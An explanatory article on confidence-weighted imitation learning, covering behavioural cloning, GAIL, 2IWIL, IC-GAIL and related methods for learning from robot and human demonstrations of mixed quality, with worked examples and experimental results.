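# Confidence-weighted imitation learning from demonstrations of varying quality

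## Why demonstrations are weighted, and what a weight does

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. A person steers a robot arm by remote control, drives a car or plays a game, and an algorithm trains a program to act the same way in the same situations. Confidence-weighted imitation learning is a family of methods for datasets where some recordings show the task done well and others badly. These methods score each recording, or each step of one, by how likely it is to be good, and make the higher-scoring parts count more in training.

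The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward that somebody has to define first. Zare, Kebria and colleagues argue in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) that defining one has become exceedingly difficult in settings such as autonomous driving, where no manageable set of rules or reward signals covers every situation. A badly designed reward also tends to produce unexpected behaviour. A competent driver, however, can demonstrate good driving without being able to write a formula for it.

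People who demonstrate a task make mistakes. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that they overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily. A program that copies them perfectly will do the same. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) give the example of learning basketball from videos of professional games, which contain 14.3 turnovers per game, not counting unrecorded errors.

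### Policies and behavioural cloning

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects on the table. An action, a, is what the system does next. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest way to get from demonstrations to a policy. It cuts the demonstrations into single state-action pairs and treats them as a supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the correct answer. The loss on one pair is −log π(a|s). It is zero if the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1, about 0.69 at a probability of one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Training minimises the mean over the dataset:

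L(π) = mean over all pairs (s,a) of −log π(a|s)

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common choice is the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action.

BC can fail even when every demonstration is excellent. The policy trains on states that the demonstrator visited, but when it runs on its own, a small error takes it slightly outside the data, where its next error is likely to be larger. A low loss on recorded data is therefore poor evidence of success on the task, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, also notes. Weighting does not remove this weakness, so a fair test of any weighting method has to run the trained policy on the task.

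### What plain copying makes of mixed data

If the same state occurs many times in a dataset with different actions, the policy that minimises the BC loss gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in that state. The loss does not depend on who acted or how well. With the squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the demonstrated actions. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean action is to drive straight into it.

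Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, worked out the averaging for a simple family of policies. They treat a dataset as a collection of k behaviours, each in its own region of the state space, and behaviour i supplies a share mᵢ of the samples. In region i the demonstrator's action varies around θᵢ·s, while the learner has a single parameter θ for all regions. Setting the derivative of the BC loss to zero, with the states scaled to the same average size in every region, gives

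θ = m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂ + … + mₖθₖ

A behaviour with 70% of the samples thus makes up 70% of the learned parameter, however good or bad it is. This result depends heavily on the model having a single parameter. A neural network can act differently in different regions, so it need not average the behaviours. For networks, the paper proves only the weaker result that if training stops at a loss of L, the loss on behaviour i can be as high as L/mᵢ. A behaviour with a tenth of the data can therefore have a loss up to ten times the overall loss.

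Their experiments support this. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a block from the left, middle or right of a table, they cut the demonstrations for one position from 21 to 9 and kept the total at 63. Success at that position fell significantly, whichever position they cut. Every behaviour in this experiment was useful, so the results show the effect of frequency and not of quality, but the same arithmetic applies when the frequent behaviour is bad.

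Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of demonstration quality directly in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They used robomimic, a public set of simulated robot tasks with demonstrations by human operators of differing skill. They trained BC policies on mixtures of demonstrations from two operators whom the dataset labels "Better" and two whom it labels "Worse", and compared how many demonstrations each mixture needed to reach the same success rate. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds, an all-Worse set had to be 1.55 times as large as an all-Better one. If each demonstration were worth as much in a mixture as in an unmixed set, a half-and-half set would have to be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as large as the all-Better set. It needed 13% more demonstrations than that, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%.

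Most of the gap between operators in the same study came from slowness, since the factor of 1.55 fell to 1.11 when the time limit was raised to 100 seconds. The additional loss from mixing their demonstrations, however, did not change. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit, policies trained on the mixed set solved 47% of episodes and policies trained on the all-Worse set solved 52%, so replacing half of the poor demonstrations with good ones made the result worse. Pooling also hurt performance when both operators were skilled. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on a single Better operator outperformed a policy trained on both. Part of the problem with mixed datasets is therefore that competent people do the task differently, and it is not obvious how a quality score would correct for that.

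### Occupancy measures and adversarial imitation

BC fits one decision at a time. Adversarial imitation compares the behaviour of the learner and the demonstrator as a whole, and for this it uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(state at step t is s)

Here γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a visit at the start counts as 1 and a visit ten steps later counts as 0.35. Multiplying ρ by 1 − γ makes it a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, and dividing ρ(s,a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in s recovers the policy. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore also matches the expert's policy.

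Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this into a practical algorithm, known as GAIL. It trains a discriminator, D(s,a), a classifier whose output is near 1 for the learner's behaviour and near 0 for the expert's. Leaving out a term that encourages randomness in the policy, the objective is

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_learner[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))]

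where E stands for the average over pairs from the named source. Training alternates between two steps. The current policy runs in the environment and the discriminator updates on the new data; then the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with −log D(s,a) as its reward, which moves it towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. With the best possible discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance that is zero only if they coincide.

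Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while BC never passed 60%. BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL also needed about as many trial runs as it had taken to train the experts by reinforcement learning, which rules it out where trial runs are dangerous or expensive.

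When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it can't serve as a reward elsewhere. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) addresses this with a variant called AIRL. Its discriminator has the form D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is learned. A high D indicates the expert, the opposite of GAIL's convention. AIRL splits f into a reward term and a term that absorbs differences with no effect on the best policy. If the reward term depends only on the state, then under some conditions on the environment it can be used to train a new policy after the environment's mechanics have changed.

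None of this helps with bad demonstrations. The "expert" in GAIL's objective is whatever the dataset contains, so GAIL will match a mediocre occupancy measure as closely as an excellent one.

### The weighted objective

The remedy is to let the pairs count unequally. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, write several existing methods as special cases of one objective:

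minimise over π: mean over all pairs of w(s,a) · (−log π(a|s))

The weight w(s,a) multiplies the loss on a state-action pair. If every weight is 1, the method is plain behavior cloning (BC). Hard filtering uses only weights of 1 or 0, which keep or drop a pair, while soft weighting uses graded values. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026), a paper on learning from ordinary users' demonstrations, points out that a single weight can also apply to a segment or a whole demonstration.

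Which weight is the right one? Wu and colleagues answer with Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of the data that comes from the good policy. The distribution of pairs in the dataset is then a mixture:

p(s,a) = α · p_good(s,a) + (1 − α) · p_bad(s,a)

The confidence r(s,a) is the probability that a pair came from the good policy, given what the pair is. By Bayes' rule,

r(s,a) = α · p_good(s,a) / p(s,a), and so p_good(s,a) = (r(s,a)/α) · p(s,a)

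The average loss under the good policy's distribution is the sum of p_good(s,a) · (−log π(a|s)) over all pairs. Substituting the second equation gives the sum of p(s,a) · (r(s,a)/α) · (−log π(a|s)), which is the average loss over the mixed data with each pair weighted by r/α. Training on the mixture with weight w = r/α therefore has the same objective as training on good demonstrations alone, even though nobody has separated the good demonstrations from the rest.

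The average of r over the mixture is α, so a set of scored pairs also gives an estimate of α. In BC, dividing by α only rescales the loss and leaves the best policy unchanged. In GAIL, the value of α matters because the weight applies to the expert's term but not the learner's, so a wrong α upsets the balance between them. The identity also corrects which states are represented as well as which actions are chosen, because pairs in states that only bad demonstrators reach have a confidence of zero and drop out. It cannot supply good behaviour that is missing from the data, and it holds exactly only if the confidences are exact.

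### One state, a thousand samples

For example, suppose a state has two possible actions, A and B. A good demonstrator contributes 300 samples and always picks A. A poor demonstrator contributes 700 and picks A only 20% of the time, giving 140 samples of A and 560 of B. A occurs in 440 of the 1,000 samples, so plain BC learns to pick A 44% of the time. This is much worse than the good demonstrator and somewhat better than the poor one.

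Of the 440 samples of A, 300 come from the good demonstrator, so the true confidence of A is 300/440, or 0.68. The good demonstrator never picks B, so the confidence of B is 0. Since α is 0.3, the weights r/α are 2.27 and 0. The weighted policy picks each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so it picks A 100% of the time.

Action A is plainly right, but its confidence is only 0.68 because the score measures which demonstrator a sample probably came from, and the poor demonstrator sometimes picks A too. Within this state, the exact value makes no difference as long as it is above zero and B's stays at zero.

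Errors on B do more harm. If a scoring method wrongly gives B a confidence of 0.2, the total score of A is still 440 × 0.68 = 300, but B now has 560 × 0.2 = 112, and the share of A falls to 300/412, about 73%. A modest error does this much damage because it applies to many samples. The damage is greater when good data is scarcer. If only 50 of the 1,000 samples came from the good demonstrator, A would occur 240 times, its true confidence would be 0.21, and the same error of 0.2 on B would leave a policy that picks A 25% of the time, compared with 24% for plain BC, which uses no scores. Confidences therefore have to be most accurate when good demonstrations are rare, which is also when weighting is most attractive.

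### Effective sample size

Weights also use up data. A sample with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so a weighted dataset is in effect smaller than it looks. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of samples, and it falls towards 1 as a single sample dominates. Multiplying all weights by the same number leaves it unchanged, so r and r/α give the same value. In the example, the true confidences give (440 × 0.68)²/(440 × 0.68²) = 440. The 560 samples of B have zero weight, but the 140 samples the poor demonstrator got right still count, whereas discarding that demonstrator would have left only 300 samples.

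| Scores in the one-state example | Share of A in the learned policy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all samples (plain BC) | 44% | 1,000 |
| True confidences: A 0.68, B 0 | 100% | 440 |
| B too high: A 0.68, B 0.2 | 73% | 748 |
| Scores swapped: A 0, B 0.68 | 0% | 560 |
| Ten samples of A at 1, the other 430 at 0.01, B 0 | 100% | 20 |

A high effective sample size does not show that the weights are correct. Both wrong scorings of B give a higher effective sample size than the true confidences do, and one of them produces a policy that never picks A. The measure is useful for the case in the last row, where the policy is still right but is based on about 20 samples. In a real task with thousands of different states, so few samples would leave most states uncovered.

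Effective sample size originally meant the number of samples, drawn directly from the target distribution, that would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula approximates this number only loosely, even in toy examples. Because the formula depends only on the weights, it counts a hundred copies of one sample as a hundred samples. Neighbouring steps of a recorded demonstration are often nearly identical, and the recording then contains less information than the formula suggests.

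### What to ask of each method

The example was easy because we knew how each demonstrator behaved and how many samples each one contributed. We seldom know this for real datasets, and the methods in the following sections differ mainly in what they use instead. We ask three things of each method.

Weights can come from people, who score single steps or rank whole demonstrations. They can also come from a classifier that compares the mixed data with a small trusted set. The classifier either learns from known good examples and an unlabelled pool (positive-unlabelled learning) or estimates how much more frequent a state-action pair is under the expert than in the mixed data (the density ratio). Some methods use no outside information and derive the weights from the learner's own predictions.

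A method that needs a human score for every step may cost more than recording better demonstrations. Guo and colleagues calculate that, on the nut-and-rod task with the 25-second limit, building a dataset from the Worse operators saves money only if they earn less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay, because their demonstrations also take longer to record. Buying poor data on purpose therefore rarely saves money, and the case for weighting is strongest when someone already has data of mixed quality.

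The weights can fail in three ways, all forms of weight collapse. They may come out nearly uniform, which reduces the method to plain BC and its 44%. They may concentrate on a handful of samples. Or they may favour the wrong behaviour, which is a real danger in the example because B is the more frequent action, and a method that mistakes frequency for quality would prefer it. Any of these can happen even when the training loss is low.

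## Confidence scores on a fifth of the data: 2IWIL and IC-GAIL

Weighting by r/α requires a confidence score for every pair, so a dataset with thousands of steps needs thousands of scores. Wu and colleagues, who brought confidence weighting to imitation learning, designed two algorithms for the case where only some pairs have a score. They argue for using human scores because judging a task takes less skill than performing it. A basketball fan, for example, can rate a pass without being able to make it.

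2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) trains a classifier to fill in the missing scores, then runs GAIL on the weighted demonstrations. IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence) skips this classifier and uses the available scores to estimate the distribution of the low-quality demonstrations.

### The setting

The demonstrations come from one optimal policy and any number of worse ones. Their distribution is the mixture p = α · p_good + (1 − α) · p_bad, where p_bad covers the data from all the worse policies. An oracle, an idealised labeller who is never wrong, gives the confidence r(s,a) for n_c of the state-action pairs. The other n_u pairs have no score.

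Both methods require two strong assumptions. The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the mixture, so the derivations fail if annotators score only the episodes that look interesting. The confidence score r must also be a true probability, so a mark out of ten does not qualify, even if it ranks the pairs correctly.

With the labelled pairs alone, the weighted version of GAIL is

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_learner[log D] + E_labelled[(r/α) · log(1 − D)]

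with the mean of the known scores standing in for α. This is correct on average, but a few labelled pairs give a very noisy picture of the expert.

### 2IWIL: filling in the missing scores

Let g(s,a) be the raw output of a classifier, high for good pairs and low for bad ones. Let ℓ(g) be its loss on a pair that is good and ℓ(−g) its loss on a pair that is bad. With separate samples of good and bad behaviour, ordinary training would minimise

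R(g) = α · E_good[ℓ(g)] + (1 − α) · E_bad[ℓ(−g)]

Nobody has those separate samples, but by Bayes' rule α · p_good = r · p and (1 − α) · p_bad = (1 − r) · p. Substituting both gives

R(g) = E_mixture[r · ℓ(g) + (1 − r) · ℓ(−g)]

A pair with a confidence of 0.7 thus counts as 70% of a good example and 30% of a bad one. This version still needs r for every pair. However, the last term equals ℓ(−g) − r · ℓ(−g), and the plain ℓ(−g) contains no r, so any pair from the mixture can help to estimate it. Taking a share β of it from the unlabelled pairs gives the risk that 2IWIL minimises:

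R(g) = E_labelled[r · (ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − β) · ℓ(−g)] + β · E_unlabelled[ℓ(−g)]

The equality holds for every β between 0 and 1, so β affects only the variance of the estimate. Wu and colleagues derive the β that minimizes this variance and then simplify the expression to β = n_u/(n_c + n_u), which is 0.8 when a fifth of the pairs have scores. The simplification assumes that r · (ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) and ℓ(−g) are nearly uncorrelated.

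That assumption can fail badly when the classifier is close to optimal. Suppose half of the pairs have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the classifier outputs exactly these values. With the logistic loss, ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), the quantity r · ℓ(g) + (1 − r) · ℓ(−g) is 0.33 on every pair, so the labelled pairs alone give the risk without sampling error, and a β above zero only adds noise.

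### Which loss, and why the risk can go negative

The classifier has to output probabilities, which only some losses allow. Minimising r · ℓ(g) + (1 − r) · ℓ(−g) with the logistic loss gives 1/(1 + e^(−g)) = r, so the output g determines the confidence r. Losses with this property are called strictly proper. The hinge loss used in support vector machines, max(0, 1 − g), is not strictly proper. Its best output is 1 for any r above one half and −1 for any r below, so confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same output. This would be a serious problem when good data is scarce. In the one-state example with only 50 good samples, the right action has a confidence of 0.21, so a hinge classifier would reject it along with the wrong action.

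Unlike the original risk, the rewritten risk can also fall below zero on a finite sample. With the logistic loss, ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g) is −g, so a labelled pair with r = 0.9 contributes −0.9g + 0.2 · log(1 + e^g) when β is 0.8. For large g this is about −0.7g, which falls without limit. Over the whole mixture, this is offset by similar pairs among the unlabelled data, because a high output adds about 0.8g for each of them. In a finite sample, however, a flexible network can learn high outputs for the few labelled pairs and low ones for the unlabelled pairs, making the measured risk negative. The true risk cannot be negative, so this is overfitting, and it appeared in preliminary experiments.

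The correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning. It splits the risk in two and stops the part that can go wrong at zero:

R(g) = E_labelled[r · ℓ(g)] + max(0, E_labelled[(1 − β − r) · ℓ(−g)] + β · E_unlabelled[ℓ(−g)])

The expression inside the maximum estimates the mean of (1 − r) · ℓ(−g), which is never negative in truth.

After training, the classifier scores the unlabelled pairs, and every pair enters GAIL's expert term with weight r/α. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary GAIL. The weights average about 1, so a small α does not shrink the expert term. The classifier's errors become errors in the weights, and nothing later in training corrects them.

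### What more labels buy

Wu and colleagues bound how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best one available to it. Apart from constants and a term for the flexibility of the network, the bound is proportional to

(3 − β)/√n_c + β/√n_u

With 500 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled pairs, this sum is 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116. An unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs would bring β to 1 and reduce the sum to 0.089, while labelling 2,000 pairs instead of 500 would reduce it to 0.067. Labels therefore matter more than unlabelled pairs, but halving the error takes roughly four times as many labels.

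The formula describes a rate of improvement but does not guarantee quality. With 4 labelled and 16 unlabelled pairs, the part of the bound shown here is, at 95% probability, more than eight times the largest loss the classifier can incur. The formula also does not show how classifier error affects the final policy's behaviour.

### IC-GAIL: supplying the bad part

IC-GAIL compares two piles of data. One is the recorded mixture, which contains a share α of good behaviour and a share 1 − α of bad. The other consists of the learner's own behaviour topped up with bad behaviour in the same proportion:

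p′ = α · p_learner + (1 − α) · p_bad

If a discriminator cannot tell the two piles apart, the bad parts cancel and the learner must match the good policy. The paper proves that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the piles is zero only when p_learner = p_good.

Samples of purely bad behaviour are not available, but the scores can stand in for them, since p_bad = p · (1 − r)/(1 − α). The objective becomes

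minimise over π, maximise over D: E_mixture[log(1 − D)] + α · E_learner[log D] + E_labelled[(1 − r) · log D]

IC-GAIL doesn't use a classifier to predict missing scores, so no prediction errors carry over into a later stage. It uses the unlabelled pairs only as part of the mixture that the learner has to reproduce, and uses the labelled pairs to correct for the bad demonstrations in that mixture.

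IC-GAIL's weak point is the α in front of the learner's term. When good data is scarce, both sets that the discriminator compares consist mostly of the same bad behaviour, so the learner's own behaviour has little effect on the reward. For example, suppose two state-action pairs are equally common in the bad data, but only the expert produces the first and only the learner produces the second, with all the non-zero densities equal. With α at one third, the reward −log D is 0.92 for the expert's pair and 0.51 for the learner's. With α at 0.05, the rewards are 0.72 and 0.67. As α approaches zero, both approach log 2, or 0.69, and the policy receives nearly the same reward whatever it does.

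The remedy in the paper is to replace α as the learner's share by λ = max(τ, α), where τ is a threshold, and to give the bad data the remaining 1 − λ. All the experiments use τ = 0.7. Good data made up about a third of the demonstrations, so λ was 0.7 throughout, and the two piles no longer had the same composition. Setting them equal gives

0.7 · p_learner + 0.3 · p_bad = 0.33 · p_good + 0.67 · p_bad

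whose solution is a learner with about 48% good behaviour and 52% bad. Plain GAIL on the same data aims at 33%. The paper acknowledges the bias, and notes that τ = 1 would bring back plain GAIL. Yet IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of five tasks, which this objective does not explain. One possibility is that a single policy network has trouble reproducing a blend of several different ways of moving and settles on one of them, but the experiments do not test this.

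### The experiments

Wu and colleagues ran their tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on five tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. For each task, they trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and saved two partly trained versions to serve as the poor demonstrators, a common way of building test data. They took equal numbers of state-action pairs from the three policies and gave confidence scores to a random 20% of the pairs.

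| Task | Numbers describing the state | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Ant | 111 | 120 | 480 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Hopper | 11 | 4 | 16 |

The counts in the last two rows are remarkably low. If they are counts of single pairs, as the paper's notation implies, then on Hopper four scores were used to estimate α and also provided the entire training signal for the 2IWIL classifier.

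The three baselines were GAIL on all the pairs without scores, GAIL on the labelled pairs without their scores, and GAIL on the labelled pairs with weights r/α. Each method ran with five random seeds, and performance was measured on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat all three baselines by a large margin. On the labelled pairs, GAIL did better with weights than without them on every task, so the scores carried useful information, but there were too few labelled pairs to reach the optimum. IC-GAIL generally finished higher, but 2IWIL learned faster, which makes it the better choice when trial runs are limited.

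The improvement was much smaller on Walker2d than on the other tasks. The baseline that uses only weighted labelled pairs ended at about 0.2 there, against at least 0.4 elsewhere, and the paper conjectures that the labels carried too little information. The number of labels alone cannot explain this, because Walker2d had a hundred times as many as Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the discriminator got stuck partway through training and held back every method.

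Two further tests used the Ant task. Performance rose with the number of unlabelled pairs, as both methods require. Adding random Gaussian noise to the confidence scores reduced performance only slightly, and the paper concludes that the methods are robust enough to use with scores from human labellers, who make mistakes.

None of the baselines uses hard filtering, such as dropping every pair that scores below a cut-off. The results therefore show that scores help, but not that graded weights are the best use of them. A third of the data was good on every task, so the experiments don't show how the methods perform when good demonstrations are rare.

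### No human scored anything

The confidence scores in these experiments came from a classifier, which is a very different source from a person who watches a video and rates it. The classifier was trained in advance on demonstrations labelled by source, and its outputs estimate exactly the quantity the theory requires. The paper describes one design for all its networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, so the 2IWIL classifier was probably learning to copy a network with the same architecture.

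The noise test does not fill this gap, because it covers only random errors that average out to zero. Both objectives are linear in r, so such errors leave the expected objective unchanged and only make training noisier, and we should expect robustness to them. People also make errors in a consistent direction, and these don't average out. A rater who gives every bad pair 0.2 instead of 0 makes the mistake that cut the share of the right action from 100% to 73% in the one-state example. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) also objects that raters can disagree about what is good, and calls the need for manual confidences a strong assumption that is hard to satisfy in practice.

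The closest test with real raters comes from classification. *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data* (2017) showed how to train a classifier g from examples of only one class if each has a confidence r. The loss on each example is ℓ(g) + ((1 − r)/r) · ℓ(−g), so an example with r = 0.9 counts almost entirely for its own class, and one with r = 0.3 counts more than twice as much for the other class.

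Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020) applied this to detecting drowsiness in drivers in *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*. Three men drove in a simulator while sensors recorded their heartbeats, and three experts used video of the drivers' faces to rate their drowsiness from 1 to 5 every minute. The researchers converted the ratings linearly into a confidence that the driver was alert. The classifier trained on these confidences classified every sample as alert, including the drowsy ones.

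They explain this by saying that drowsiness is hard to see in a face, so even experts rate it too low. The conversion also seems to have contributed. A sample counted as alert if its median rating was below 3, which means at least two of the three experts had given it a 1 or a 2. The linear formula cannot give such a sample a confidence below 0.5, so no training example counted more for drowsy than for alert. Anyone who uses human grades has to choose a formula for turning them into probabilities, and that choice can decide the outcome.

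Shinoda and colleagues correct the confidence scores by replacing each score r with r^k. With k = 3, 0.8 becomes 0.51 and 0.5 becomes 0.13, but the order of the samples stays the same. They cannot determine the right k from data of one class alone, so they also need an outside estimate of how often a good classifier would mistake an alert driver for a drowsy one. They choose the k that reproduces this rate. The corrected classifier scored 68, 49 and 51 on the F-measure for the three drivers (100 is perfect), compared with 60, 66 and 56 for a classifier trained on fully labelled data. In a simulated test, the correction still helped when the assumed rate was wrong by half.

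Skewed scores should harm 2IWIL less, because its data includes bad behaviour as well as good. But lenient raters would still push all the weights towards the same value, and with equal weights 2IWIL is the same as plain GAIL. A correction like r^k would need similar outside knowledge, such as a reliable figure for α. No experiment has yet used human scores to test how much skew harms 2IWIL or IC-GAIL, or whether a correction helps.

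Human grading is also slow. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful robot runs into high, medium and low quality. They spread the work over 15 days to limit fatigue, with at most 160 runs in a session. They needed written criteria for each task, such as how many times the robot may drop the object in a medium-quality run. Each run got a single grade, which gives far less information than a probability for each step.

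### Borrowing scores from another environment

Scores that are hard to collect on a real robot may be easy to collect in a simulation of it. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) start from scored demonstrations in a source environment and unscored ones in a target environment, whose states and actions may have a different format. They assume that each useful action in one environment has a counterpart in the other with a matching effect.

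The method first trains a network on the source data. An encoder turns each state-action pair into features, and a decoder predicts the confidence from them. Both then stay fixed while a second encoder learns to turn the target robot's pairs into features of the same kind. This training is adversarial because individual source and target pairs are not matched. Discriminators are trained to distinguish source features from target features, while the new encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. The discriminators compare short sequences as well as single steps, because the order of events helps to identify them. Further discriminators compare the predicted confidences. Finally, the decoder scores the target data, and the scores serve as weights in imitation learning.

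In one test, confidence scores from a simulated arm with seven joints were transferred to an arm with five, which had to learn to reach the centre of a plate. When the target data mixed optimal runs with runs that had timed out, plain GAIL succeeded in 43% of trials, compared with 93% using the transferred confidences and 100% using the true ones. In a harder setting, collisions and near misses replaced the timed-out runs and the states were more difficult to align. Plain GAIL then succeeded in 21% of trials and the transferred confidences raised this to 52%, but even the true confidences gave only 60%. In both settings, the transferred confidences gave most of the improvement that the true ones did. The method also outperformed its competitors when the source was a simulated arm and the target was a real one placing a cube on a shelf.

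Poorly transferred scores can be worse than none. In the easier plate-reaching test, a version that aligned only the features of single steps succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 43% for plain GAIL. When Cao and colleagues made the mix of source demonstrations very different from the target's, the return on a five-legged version of Ant fell from 1,525 to 1,346, still far above plain GAIL's 508. The remaining limitation is that the user has to trust the correspondence for any new pair of robots.

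### Computing scores from the movement

*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes confidence labels with a formula, so nobody has to assign them by hand. At each step, the formula uses the angle between the gripper's direction of movement and the direction of the target. Confidence is nearly 1 for a movement straight at the target, falls smoothly as the angle grows, and is 0 beyond a chosen "noise angle".

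The scores feed into IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single function that determines both the reward and the policy, so it doesn't need to train a policy against a discriminator as GAIL does. The paper builds two versions, modelled on 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. CIQL-E weights the expert data by r/α, so it ignores steps with zero confidence. CIQL-A adds the bad behaviour to the learner's side, as IC-GAIL does, which gives those steps a negative reward and teaches the policy to avoid them.

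In this test, unlike the MuJoCo ones, people gave the demonstrations by steering a simulated arm to grasp an object. The researchers sorted the recordings into Better, Worse and Failed by how long they took. Each row below uses 30 demonstrations in total.

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn, no scores | IQ-Learn, steps beyond the noise angle dropped | CIQL-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 67% | 86% | 87% |
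| Worse | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Better and Worse | 28% | 51% | 92% |
| Better and Failed | 57% | 78% | 84% |
| Worse and Failed | 32% | 63% | 66% |

Without scores, training on the Better and Worse data together gave poorer results than training on Worse alone, as Guo and colleagues also found for behavioural cloning. Across all the datasets, CIQL-A improved on unscored IQ-Learn by 40 percentage points, CIQL-E by 30, and simply discarding movements in the wrong direction by 27. Most of CIQL-E's benefit therefore came from discarding those movements. Grading the rest added little, and on some datasets CIQL-E did worse than discarding alone.

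The formula is a rule about what good movement looks like, not an estimate of r in the sense of Bayes' rule, and it holds only where the best path is a straight line to a known target. An operator who correctly steered around an obstacle would score badly. Bu and colleagues had to run the trained policies to find that a noise angle between 20° and 60° worked best. At 10°, the rule marked good steps as noise, which hurt CIQL-A in particular because it penalises steps marked that way. On a block-stacking task, they applied the rule only to the approach and set the confidence of the grasping and placing steps by hand to 1.5, which is too high to be a probability. Successful grasps rose from 33% to 66%, but complete stacks rose only from 1.5% to 7.5%.

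### Graded scores since 2025

Some recent work keeps graded scores as training weights. *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) used data from 244 university students who worked through probability problems with a tutoring program. For each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, solve it with the program or read a worked solution. Two people graded the tests taken before and after the tutoring without seeing each other's marks. The method turns a continuous quality score z into a weight 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where the user sets k, and applies the weight to each decision in the imitation loss. It predicted the choices of students in a later semester better than seven other methods. Islam's dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), reports that adding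 the weaker students' data without such scores made the results worse. These results measure how well a model predicts decisions, which is weaker evidence than a gain in student learning.

The largest recent use of human quality scores gives them to the model as input instead of turning them into weights. In *π0.7*, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each training episode with its speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and flag the segments that contain a mistake. The model receives these labels alongside the instruction and camera images, and learns how behavior differs between scores. When the model runs, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. Poor episodes keep their full weight in training but need not affect how the robot behaves under that prompt.

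In a laundry-folding test, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their data, with and without labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Adding weaker data could make the model worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell. The test removes all three kinds of label together, so it doesn't show how much the quality labels contribute, and none of the models use them as weights.

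A score used as an input only has to mean the same thing each time. It does not have to be a probability, so the calibration that 2IWIL depends on is unnecessary. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) goes further and sorts its scores into bins with equal numbers of demonstrations, which keeps the order of the scores but discards the distances between them.

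People also find it easier to rank demonstrations than to assign them probabilities. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes COMPILER, a method in which annotators compare two demonstrations and record an answer only if one is clearly better. The method estimates the expert's occupancy measure from these comparisons and uses it in GAIL-style training. 2IWIL can't use such comparisons directly, and it performs less well when its confidence scores must be derived from rankings.

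## Learning the weights from a few rankings: CAIL

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAIL, a method that uses a ranking of a few demonstrations. CAIL treats the weight of every state-action pair as a free variable. It trains an imitation model on the weighted data, checks whether the model orders the ranked demonstrations correctly, and adjusts the weights to fix any errors.

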